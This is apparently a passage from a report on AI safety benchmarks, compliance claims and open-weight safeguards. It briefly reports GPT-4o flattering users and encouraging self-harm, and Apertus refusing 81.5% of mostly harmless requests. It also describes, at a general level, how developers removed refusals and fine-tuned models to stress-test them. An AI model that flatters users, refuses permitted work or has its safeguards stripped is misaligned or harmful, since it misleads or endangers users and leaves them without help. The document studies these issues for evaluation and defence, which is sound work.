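### From a score to actual harm

A developer's safety claim is usually about what happens outside the test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the distinction. About 81% tested only for risks that researchers already understood.

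Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. By this method, the model would give about one harmful answer on self-harm and about seven hateful answers per 100,000 queries. The estimate assumes that test prompts resemble what people ask, and it leaves out how much damage each answer does.

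Many AI tests offer only weak evidence that they measure what they claim to. *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, covered 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and that nearly half offered no justification or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a one-point difference between two models is due to chance.

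### Which tests developers report

Developers choose which safety tests to report when they release a model, and many have reported none. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) catalogued 144 public safety datasets and examined the releases behind the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Of the 29 releases, 13 reported no safety results. Eleven of the other 16 used at least some undisclosed data, and three of those used only undisclosed data, so outsiders can't calculate how scores on the undisclosed tests correlate with capabilities.

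TruthfulQA was the most popular public dataset, with results in eight of the releases, followed by BBQ with six. TruthfulQA is also among the tests whose scores most closely follow model ability. Röttger and colleagues note that developers often listed it as a test of ability, so not all of them were claiming a safety gain.

Desai and colleagues checked whether 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026 reported any of the 39 safety benchmarks in their study. Only four did, though the others may have used different tests. Three reported BBQ accuracy, which was the only measure of bias for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

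Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other tests of bias, perhaps because BBQ questions also require reasoning. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. When BBQ accuracy rises from one release to the next, the developer may have reduced the model's prejudice or may only have improved its reasoning.

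## Do compliance claims match legal duties and conduct?

To judge a compliance claim, a reader needs to know what the law required of the developer at the time and what the developer did. Several open-model developers have claimed to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires rather little of most open models.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act treats a language model that can perform many kinds of task as a general-purpose model. Article 53 gives the provider of such a model, usually its developer, four main duties:

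- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including opt-outs from data mining
- publish a summary of the training data

None of these requirements sets a score that the model has to reach. Article 53 requires only the copyright policy and the training-data summary from developers of open-source models, if they publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

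Duties aimed at dangerous behaviour apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Article 55 requires their developers to test them (including by red-teaming), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Open-source models that pose systemic risk get no exemption.

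The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but it did not propose moving the dates for general-purpose models.

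### Claims before and after the duties began

In August 2024 the German company Aleph Alpha presented its Pharia model as compliant. In December the French start-up Pleias followed with Pleias 1.0, a family of small models that it called the first to comply fully with the EU AI Act. Apertus, developed by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, came out in September 2025. Its technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), calls the models "compliant" in its title. The text makes a narrower claim, that the developers designed their data filters so that the models would comply with the "data provisions" of the Act.

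| Model | Released | Start of the duties | Deadline for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharia | August 2024 | About 11 months later | August 2027 |
| Pleias 1.0 | December 2024 | About 8 months later | August 2027 |
| Apertus | September 2025 | One month earlier | On release |

Aleph Alpha and Pleias could not have broken these duties in 2024, whatever their models were like. They could prepare for the duties, which a buyer planning to use a model for several years might value. But the Commission published its template for the training-data summary only in July 2025, so neither company could have filled it in at launch. The Aurora-M team similarly cited the US executive order before any official testing guidance existed.

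It is also unclear whether Pleias was first. Aleph Alpha had called Pharia compliant more than three months earlier, so Pleias's claim to be first depends on the word "fully". Pleias could point to its training data, which it said was all either out of copyright or under a permissive licence. Most models aren't trained this way, but the Act doesn't require it, and a developer can comply while using copyrighted pages whose owners haven't opted out. Nobody has ruled on the claim, and the Act doesn't provide for anyone to certify a general-purpose model as compliant.

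The duties in Article 53 may not have applied to Pleias 1.0. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that it would generally treat a text model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. By the usual estimate, the largest Pleias 1.0 model, with 3 billion parameters, would have needed about 5.6 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Pleias's main dataset had about 2 trillion, so unless the company trained on it nearly three times over, the model probably fell below the threshold.

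The Apertus developers also claimed a first. In *Apertus*, EPFL's launch announcement, technical lead Imanol Schlag calls the model "the first of its kind" to have multilingualism, transparency and compliance as "foundational design principles". This claim would be hard to refute, because a rival would have to show what its own designers had in mind. The announcement is more careful about the law, saying only that the developers gave "due consideration" to the Act's transparency obligations and to Swiss law on copyright and data protection.

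Later documents are more careful still. The version of Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues' *Apertus* published at the ACL conference in July 2026 kept "compliant" in its title, but its abstract described the problem with other models as one of "data responsibility", where the 2025 abstract had said "data compliance". Apertus 1.5 came with a training-data summary on the Commission's template and a document on transparency and copyright. In *Apertus V1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write of these documents that they "make no claim about their legal sufficiency". By then the Commission could impose fines, which may have encouraged caution, though the report doesn't give a reason. The disclaimer is less useful for advertising than the earlier statements, but it comes with the most documents for a reader to check.

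### What Apertus did with its data

Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated crawlers should not visit. AI developers who respect these files usually apply the version in place when the page was collected. If a newspaper opted out in 2024, its articles from a 2019 crawl would stay in the training data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large collections, then took the top million English sites and the top million in other languages. In January 2025 they downloaded the robots.txt file of every site they could still reach. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its text from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

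Under Article 53, developers must identify and respect opt-outs, but it doesn't mention those that arrive after a crawl, so the team arguably did more than the law requires. The method still misses a lot, because the team treated a site as usable if it couldn't find a robots.txt file, and an author whose novel appears on somebody else's website can't control that site's file.

Developers can say they "respect opt-outs" whether they keep or remove sites they have not checked, but the choice can greatly change how much data they have left. One source for Apertus 1.5 is MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Xu and colleagues removed the sites known to have opted out, which made up about 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. More than nine-tenths of the collection therefore came from sites whose preferences they had not checked.

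The removal of personal data was narrower than the announcement suggests. EPFL says that the developers filtered the training data "to remove personal data". According to the technical report, they searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. If a web page gave a woman's name, street, illness and email address, the filter would remove only the email address. The team also left all three types of data in its code and mathematics datasets, where the search produced too many false alarms. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the filtering "best-effort", which is fair for hundreds of terabytes of text, but a reader of the announcement would expect more.

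The team used a training method called the Goldfish loss to limit copying. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token of a text from the ones before it. The Goldfish loss skips some tokens, so training never corrects the model's guesses at those points. If the model later starts to recite the text, it has to guess the skipped tokens, and one wrong guess can make its output diverge from the original.

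Apertus skipped roughly 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, or 2%. A 500-token passage would contain about ten skipped tokens. If the model guessed each one correctly half the time, it would reproduce the passage about once in a thousand attempts. A 50-token passage would contain about one skipped token, so the model would reproduce it about half the time. The method should therefore protect long extracts much better than short ones.

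Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the method by inserting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, into the training data between one and 128 times. They report that it suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages inserted 128 times. It does not prevent close paraphrase, and it could also fail if slightly different copies of a text lead training to skip different tokens.

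The Apertus developers published their filtering code and listed their datasets, so anyone can look for opted-out sites that the filter missed. This makes the claim riskier to fake than a bare statement of compliance. The developers also gave up usable text to honor opt-outs. But respecting opt-outs doesn't make a model less likely to explain how to build a bomb. "Compliant" in the title of the Apertus report refers to the rights of people whose words went into the model, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model is safe.

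### Safety tests that the Act did not require

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

operations, or 63% of the threshold for systemic risk. Apertus 1.5 added about 2 trillion tokens, which brings the total to roughly 7 × 10^24. A model of this size would cross the line at about 24 trillion tokens. Unless the Commission designates Apertus as a systemic risk anyway, its duties under the Act mostly concern data and disclosure, and the law doesn't oblige its developers to red-team it.

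Xu and colleagues still made an "abliterated" version of each candidate for release, with its tendency to refuse removed, and tested how useful that version would be to someone planning harm. They reasoned that anyone can train an open model to stop refusing, so its refusals are weak evidence of what a determined person could get from it.

The team reviewed the candidates by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian for risks including weapons, child sexual abuse, cyber-attacks, disinformation and harmful health advice. A single likely and severe danger could block the release. The head of safety and security made a recommendation that informed the final decision.

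Three outside organisations also had early access:

- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested whether the models would help with cyber-attacks.
- Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus of the Swiss defence ministry assessed the overall risk.

The abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the team found that none contained enough information to build one at home or added to what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found limited use for attacks, much less than with other common open-weight models. The candidates consistently warned users about dangerous health advice except in Serbian, which was chosen to represent languages with less training data. The team did not consider this serious enough to stop the release.

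The weapons review was narrower than its name suggests because it assumed an attacker working at home. It did not cover making biological weapons, which needs special equipment, or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues consider those tests less important for a medium-sized model. They keep the test criteria private because publishing them could help an attacker, but they offer the full review on request. The technical report contains only the developers' summary of the outside reviewers' findings. All the results it describes favoured release, so they can't show whether the team would have held back a model it had spent months building.

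The results on two standard benchmarks were mixed.

| Test | Apertus 1.0, 8B | Apertus 1.5, 8B | Apertus 1.0, 70B | Apertus 1.5, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful requests that succeed | 35.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| WMDP: questions on hazardous knowledge answered correctly | 51.4% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Against the smaller version of Apertus 1.5, 1.3% of direct harmful requests succeeded, but 31.5% succeeded when they used tricks people had written to get around its safeguards. The overall success rate against Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, was 1.6%. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse of Apertus is the model's limited ability, rather than its training to refuse.

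That training also made the models overcautious. On a hard set of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless, the smaller model refused 3.6% after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% by release. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so 81.5% overstates the problem, but the rise is still very large.

Apertus 1.5's developers did more than the law required. They disclosed bad results, considered the risk of tampering and gave outsiders access, though they could have called the model compliant without doing any of this.

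### Turning the Act into tests

The Act does not come with tests, so a compliance claim tells readers less about safety than it could. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tried to supply some in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They also make a priority claim, that theirs is the first "technical interpretation" of the Act. The word "technical" matters because they cite a 2023 study that had already compared models with a draft of the law, though without running benchmarks.

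They started from the ethical principles in the Act's preamble, such as fairness and privacy. For each principle, they listed technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks to measure them. Fairness, for example, led to a requirement that models avoid biased answers, which they measured with BBQ and two other tests. They scored every benchmark from 0 to 1 and averaged the results.

The 12 models they tested, all now old, had overall scores between 0.72 and 0.84. The table shows five of them.

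| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy | Transparency | Fairness | Society and environment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

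Mistral 7B's score for robustness and safety was less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's, but its overall average was only 0.12 lower, because every model scored almost perfectly on privacy and on society and environment. The privacy scores don't show that the models protected privacy, because Guldimann and colleagues say that the available tests couldn't detect memorised material in any of the models. They also call many privacy tests simplistic and brittle.

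They also had to leave out the quality of the training data because the developers had not released the data. That is a serious gap for general-purpose models, whose legal duties are largely about data. Data quality would be much easier to assess for Apertus, whose datasets are public.

No overall score corresponds to compliance, because the Act doesn't set a pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues combined duties for general-purpose models with stricter ones for high-risk systems, such as AI that decides who gets into a school. A developer of an open model might have to meet only two of the many requirements they measured. They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results should not be treated as legally binding. A developer who advertised "0.84 on the AI Act" would be misusing it. COMPL-AI is more useful for showing how much interpretation it takes to turn a sentence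 in the Act into a number.

### Promises by larger companies

Big companies have made many public promises about safety, and two groups of researchers have scored them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that AI companies began signing in 2023, including promises to red-team their models, protect unreleased weights from theft and report their models' limits.

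Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

Companies met 53% of the criteria on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments.

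Protection of model weights had the lowest scores, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the other details better. Each company was scored on three criteria, for a total of 48. The three best companies met two each, and the other two that scored above zero could have met only one each, which gives eight out of 48, or 17%.

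The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies received the points even though they didn't make models that generate images or sound. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

These figures measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight in the second group, but the first seven may already have been doing more safety work.

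The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers promises in more detail. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The study scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

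The researchers, who work for SaferAI, also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. That objection is weaker for the practices in the right-hand column, which all come from AI companies. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most easily from other industries. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Kalev and colleagues' study of US employers suggests that lacking such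 an executive is a serious omission, since measures there worked best when somebody was responsible for them.

Stelling and colleagues scored the documents but did not investigate whether companies followed them. They found that many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. For example, companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate". They also found that some companies had weakened a commitment in a later version without a clear explanation.

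### When a false claim breaks the law

Some of these frameworks now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

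Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as breaking a framework. This uncertainty mattered in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high risk of aiding cyber-attacks. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The allegation doesn't establish a breach, but the dispute was over how to interpret one sentence in OpenAI's own framework.

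Enforcing a company's own promises could also lead it to make weaker ones. A company that commits to "test every model for 30 days" risks a fine if it stops after 20, but it risks almost nothing if it commits only to "test as appropriate." Unless the law sets a minimum, careful lawyers will prefer the second wording, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found too vague could become vaguer.

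Illinois has tried to make claims easier to check by requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Gujarat experiment suggests that the law's effect will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

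Older laws against deceptive marketing apply to a much wider range of companies. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment firms, settled with Global Predictions, an adviser that had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The regulator found the claim false, and the firm paid $175,000. The claim resembles those about open models because it combined being first with a suggestion of official approval.

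The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado said that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent tests showed 53% accuracy on general text.

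In both FTC cases the problem was a lack of evidence for claims about what the product could do. The Global Predictions case shows that a regulator may also object to the word "first", but the company had made other false claims about its use of AI. Regulators would find it much harder to pursue a developer who called a model "the first red-teamed according to" a guideline and had done the red-teaming, even if customers took the phrase to mean more than it did.

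### Which rules reach small teams

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Small open-model teams |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: copyright policy and data summary | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Some |
| AI Act: duties on systemic risk | Mainly developers of models above 10^25 operations | Almost none |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | None in practice |
| Illinois's audits | Large frontier developers | None |
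| US law on deceptive marketing | Businesses of any size | Companies, but probably few volunteers |

Even the AI Act's basic duties don't apply to many small teams, because most of them adapt a model that somebody else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Aurora-M's team added 435 billion tokens of training to a model that had already trained on almost 1.6 trillion, an increase of about 28%. If the guidelines had existed then, the Act's duties for general-purpose models probably wouldn't have applied to the team, and those of the US executive order almost certainly didn't.

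A small team can truthfully call its model "AI Act compliant" because the Act imposes no duties on it. A buyer can't tell this from the label and may have duties of its own. For instance, a company that builds a hiring tool on the model could be subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the team's claim doesn't cover.

Deceptive marketing law is the law most likely to cover a false claim by a small company. It is harder to apply to volunteers who give their model away, because the FTC polices commerce. The FTC would have an easier case against a business that sold a service based on the model and repeated the volunteers' claim in its advertising.

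## Which safety measures do open-model developers take, and who rewards them?

Developers of open models have few legal duties, so most of their safety work is voluntary. Some measures take little effort, such as adding a warning to a model card. Others take months and have to start before training. Developers will choose these longer measures only if they care about the result or somebody rewards them for it.

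### What changes once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were soon downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies.

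Developers can publish filters along with an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model can leave them off. Safety tuning is part of the weights and harder to remove, but further training can undo it. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Casper and colleagues report that people have also deliberately trained thousands of open-weight text models to drop their safeguards. They write that enough data and training can remove the safeguards from any model, so developers can only hope to make removal slow and expensive.

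Public weights help safety because researchers outside the company can study the model directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best of its time.

### What developers say they do

Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models. They considered organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025 and took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. From each they chose the most downloaded model family as of October 2025. They graded each report by the length of its discussion of each safeguard: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

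| Safeguard | What it involves | Language models with any mention, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Keeping material that teaches dangerous abilities out of the training data | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Training the model so that later changes are less likely to bring out harmful behaviour | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Modifying the model as an attacker might, then measuring what it can do | 1 |
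| Staged release | Giving limited access first and watching for problems before publishing the weights | 0 |
| Provenance tools | Identifying a model and tracing its modified copies | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests. The reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on data curation, those for three other models had a paragraph, and the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a section. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models, mostly ones that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Two of those models' reports had a few sentences on data curation and nothing on the other safeguards. Across all sixteen models and five safeguards, 71 of the 80 entries were "no mention".

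Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have taken safety measures they didn't report, and the survey didn't judge whether the reported measures worked. A developer could therefore improve its grade by writing more about the same work. The survey also excludes separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published, because users can switch them off. It covers releases only up to October 2025. The developers of Apertus 1.5, released in 2026, tested versions with the tendency to refuse removed, so gpt-oss is no longer the only model tested this way.

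Even so, poor record-keeping alone does not easily explain the pattern. Tampering is the best-known risk of releasing weights, and a company that had paid for tests with reassuring results would have good reason to mention them.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make modified versions, which it kept private, as dangerous as it could in biology and cyber-attacks. It wanted to know whether a skilled attacker could push the model to the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

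OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) answers no to both questions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in more detail in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They were able to remove the model's refusals almost completely without reducing its general ability. But the modified versions still did worse on most tests than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

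The gain over other open models was small. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than a version of DeepSeek-R1. Wallace and colleagues had not modified the other models in the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller.

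These tests were much harder to treat as a formality than red-teaming "according to" a document with no pass mark. OpenAI had set a level at which it would consider the model dangerous, and a model could reach it. The company had recently treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A bad result would have put the release of gpt-oss at risk after OpenAI had used 2.1 million hours of specialised chip time to train the larger gpt-oss model.

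OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. The model card summarises the three highly urgent ones that OpenAI did not adopt, which a company that only wanted an endorsement could have left out. But OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, and its own Safety Advisory Group decided what the results meant.

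The comparison with other open models also offers limited reassurance, because small increases in capability can add up over many releases. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available. But suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the best existing one. The best open model would then score 30 points higher, although no single release made much difference. Developers would catch this increase if they measured every model against a fixed limit such as High.

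OpenAI notes that its results probably understate what a model can do, because better tools and techniques could raise the scores. Nobody can recall gpt-oss, so an attacker can apply techniques developed after its release. The developer of a closed model could test it again and withdraw it if the results changed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that prompts can't extract it and an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which the team had removed documents related to biological threats. The models were otherwise alike, so any difference between them came from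 the filtering, whereas the Aurora-M team's safety comparison had no such control.

The team measured what the models knew with the biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons and cyber-attacks. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868, and also used a format in which the model doesn't see the choices side by side.

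In that second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Safeguards that developers add after training had withstood less than a tenth of that. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it soon undid the main alternative safeguard. This should matter to honest developers, who often adapt a model and want to keep its protections.

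Filtering failed when the team supplied the missing information along with the question. Given the summary of a biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as an unfiltered model. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the failure matters less if the information is easy to find, because an attacker could search for it without a model. A model might still help a novice understand what the search turns up. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the background knowledge is worse at giving such help.

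Other teams also need to check the resistance to retraining. Researchers often report that the safeguards they design survive thousands of training examples, and outsiders then break them within a few hundred steps. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Deep Ignorance*, add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, but nobody knows how big.

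### The same sentence can describe strong and weak filtering

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but with much less apparent benefit. It removed some harmful material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not cut the biology data in this way. After both models had lost their tendency to refuse, they did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not brought "easy wins".

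One likely reason is that a model can learn a subject from half the usual amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered more aggressively. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a long list, or about 8% of the main training data. The models also differed greatly in size, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from fewer examples.

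Both teams could truthfully write that they had "filtered harmful biology data from training", but a reader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell which model would be harder to misuse. Casper and colleagues had this problem when they tried to explain the conflicting results, because model cards often leave out how much data the developers removed. From the work published so far, they conclude that filtering can durably limit knowledge of a whole scientific field. It works less well on general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, or on very narrow topics. Computer security is especially hard to filter because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

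Filtering is cheap in computing terms. In *Deep Ignorance* it used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The other costs are larger:

- Developers lose harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues had a second program check the documents that their word list had flagged in the last stage of training, it approved nearly half of them.
- Mistakes are expensive. A team may learn that its filter was too weak only after a long training run, and then has to choose between repeating the run and releasing the model anyway.
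- Small teams that build on somebody else's model, as the Aurora-M team did, can't do it at all.

Only a model's original developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of its original training data, whereas a team that adapts the model later can add refusals in a few days. Effective filtering would therefore be a good sign of a careful developer, if the developer also published enough for others to check it. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, unfiltered models and code. They also reported a failed attempt to suppress the knowledge further by training on false information about biology.

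### Whether downloads follow documentation

If users preferred models with thorough safety work, developers would have a commercial reason to do it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
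|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy, listing forbidden uses | 106 | 21.2% |

They then counted words related to safety in each card and compared the counts with downloads. The two were almost unrelated, with one accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the other (R² below 0.01). The counts were more closely related to who developed the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Chae and colleagues infer that companies write these cards according to their own habits, with little pressure from users.

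Counting keywords can reward developers for mentioning risks without testing for them. Suppose one model card says "We have not tested this model for bias, privacy or cybersecurity risks", and another reports in a single line that outside testers tried 5,000 harmful requests. The first could easily contain more safety keywords. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave only broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and described no tests.

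If keyword counts are a poor measure of safety work, users could be rewarding good work that the counts miss. All 500 models in the study were popular, so it can't show whether poor documentation keeps a model from becoming popular. People also choose models for their price, size and ability, which could hide a modest preference for safety. The result is decent evidence that a developer doesn't need a detailed model card to attract users, but weaker evidence that users ignore safety.

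An acceptable use policy, which might forbid using a model to make weapons or harass people, can look like a safeguard without working as one. About 61% of the 500 models came with permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, that give everyone broad rights to use and modify them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence leaves little legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so many users will never know it exists. Even when a policy is legally binding, the developer usually can't see who is breaking it.

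Comparing downloads of tuned and untuned versions of one model wouldn't show whether safety tuning itself attracts downloads, because many researchers want an untuned version to build on. Hugging Face could run a better test by displaying safety results on a random selection of model pages and seeing whether downloads changed. Similarly, papers that claim to be first might gain more citations because of the claim or because the work is new, so a fair comparison would need papers of similar novelty with and without the word "first".

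### Who pays for safety when the model is free

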